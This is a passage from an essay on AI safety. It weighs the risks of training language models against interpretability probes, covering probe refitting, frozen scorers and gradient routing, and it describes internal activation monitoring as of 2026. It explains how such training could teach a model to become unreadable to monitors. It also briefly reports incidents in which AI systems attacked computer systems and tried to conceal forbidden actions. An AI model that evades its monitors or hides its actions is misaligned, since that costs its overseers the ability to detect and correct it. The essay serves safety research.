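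Goodfire, the interpretability company behind RLFR, turns this reply into a plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. Testing happens once before release, so it can use slower tools that take more compute, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that investigate a model at length. The essay acknowledges that if all the tools share an assumption, such as superposition, they may share blind spots too. In the example with 20 bad habits, testing could then find none of them instead of 18.

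The evidence so far on how much training on internals damages other tools is mildly encouraging. Goodfire reports that RLFR kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that its probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, but Libon and colleagues also found that fresh probes worked after training. Neither group looked for a model with its own reasons to avoid detection.

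Refitting is more contentious. Nanda worries most about methods that refit a probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, because they put pressure on the model to become unreadable to any such probe. With a frozen probe, training only has to defeat that one, and a new probe will probably work afterwards. So the same pressure that makes refitting more effective as an objective could make monitoring harder. Libon and colleagues found that most layers stayed readable with refitting, but they trained for only 50 steps on harmfulness. Another commenter suspects that reinforcement learning could be worse than sending gradients through the probe, because what the model learns might defeat more probes at once. Nobody in the discussion offers an experiment that settles this.

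As with refitting, much depends on what the model would have to give up to avoid detection. A superficial feature is easy to drop, but hiding one that the task needs lowers performance. Nanda makes the related point that an intervention must be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task. If the model can also do well by learning what the designer wants, the intervention only has to make the unwanted solution harder than the wanted one.

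Goodfire calls this "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is how training computes its gradients). In its toy example, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate speech, but the designer wants it to learn only the maths. Removing the gradient along the pirate directions fails, as it did for Grant and colleagues with the evil persona, because pirate speech still lowers the training loss and the model learns it another way.

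Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but describes a system that would avoid the most direct failure. In Byrnes's simplified picture of the human brain, beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. A reward can depend on a belief, such as the belief that a distant friend is suffering, but it changes only desires, so nothing directly pushes the belief to become unreadable. In a later correction, Byrnes says this protection is incomplete, because if the system happens to try a form of deception that doesn't trigger the alarm, the reward will still make that form more common.

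A frozen scorer gives a language model much the same protection, with the same gap for text that the probe misjudges. Some commenters suggest getting closer to Byrnes's picture with gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen parameters. Probe rewards would then update only the parameters for desires, though the commenters acknowledge that a language model may not have a separate set of parameters for desires.

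*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* accepts training on internals under two conditions. The developer must run its safety evaluations on the version from before that training, and must make that version as widely available as the new one. Keeping and testing the earlier version takes little effort and is sensible, because the training can't yet have made the tools less reliable. But those tests can't reveal problems that arise later. Releasing the earlier version would also give users a model with the faults the training was meant to fix.

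### Internal monitoring in 2026

In 2026 this dispute concerns tools that developers have begun to rely on. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

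Lindsey writes that as models do more reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) covers AI monitoring in general. It defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

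These developments strengthen the arguments both for and against training on model internals. As written reasoning becomes less informative, a training signal that can reach what the text leaves out becomes more useful, but so does an internal monitor that training hasn't spoiled. The developments also weaken one argument for experimenting freely. When defending such research, Nanda considered it unsettled whether interpretability was useful for testing models at all, and described Anthropic's uses of it as experimental. A developer that depends on internal monitors to catch misbehaviour has more to lose from training against them.

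Practical obstacles may not keep developers from training on model internals for long. Nanda expected them to avoid it unless the gains were large, because it would complicate finely tuned training systems. When a commenter asked why adding a probe's score to the reward would be so hard, Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". Someone replied that it would take a few days at most. The discussion also includes the point that an ordinary reward model is already close to a probe, since it often computes its score as a weighted sum of last-layer activations. But those activations belong to a separate model, so this precedent supports using frozen scorers more than penalizing the student's own activations.

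The commenter who defended held-out checks fears that developers will adopt any method that appears to solve reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it spoils detection. That would put the burden of proof on critics. Goodfire accepts this burden for its own proposals, at least in its essay. It describes every proposed way of keeping training and testing separate as hypothetical, and says each would need extensive testing before anyone used it in a frontier training run.
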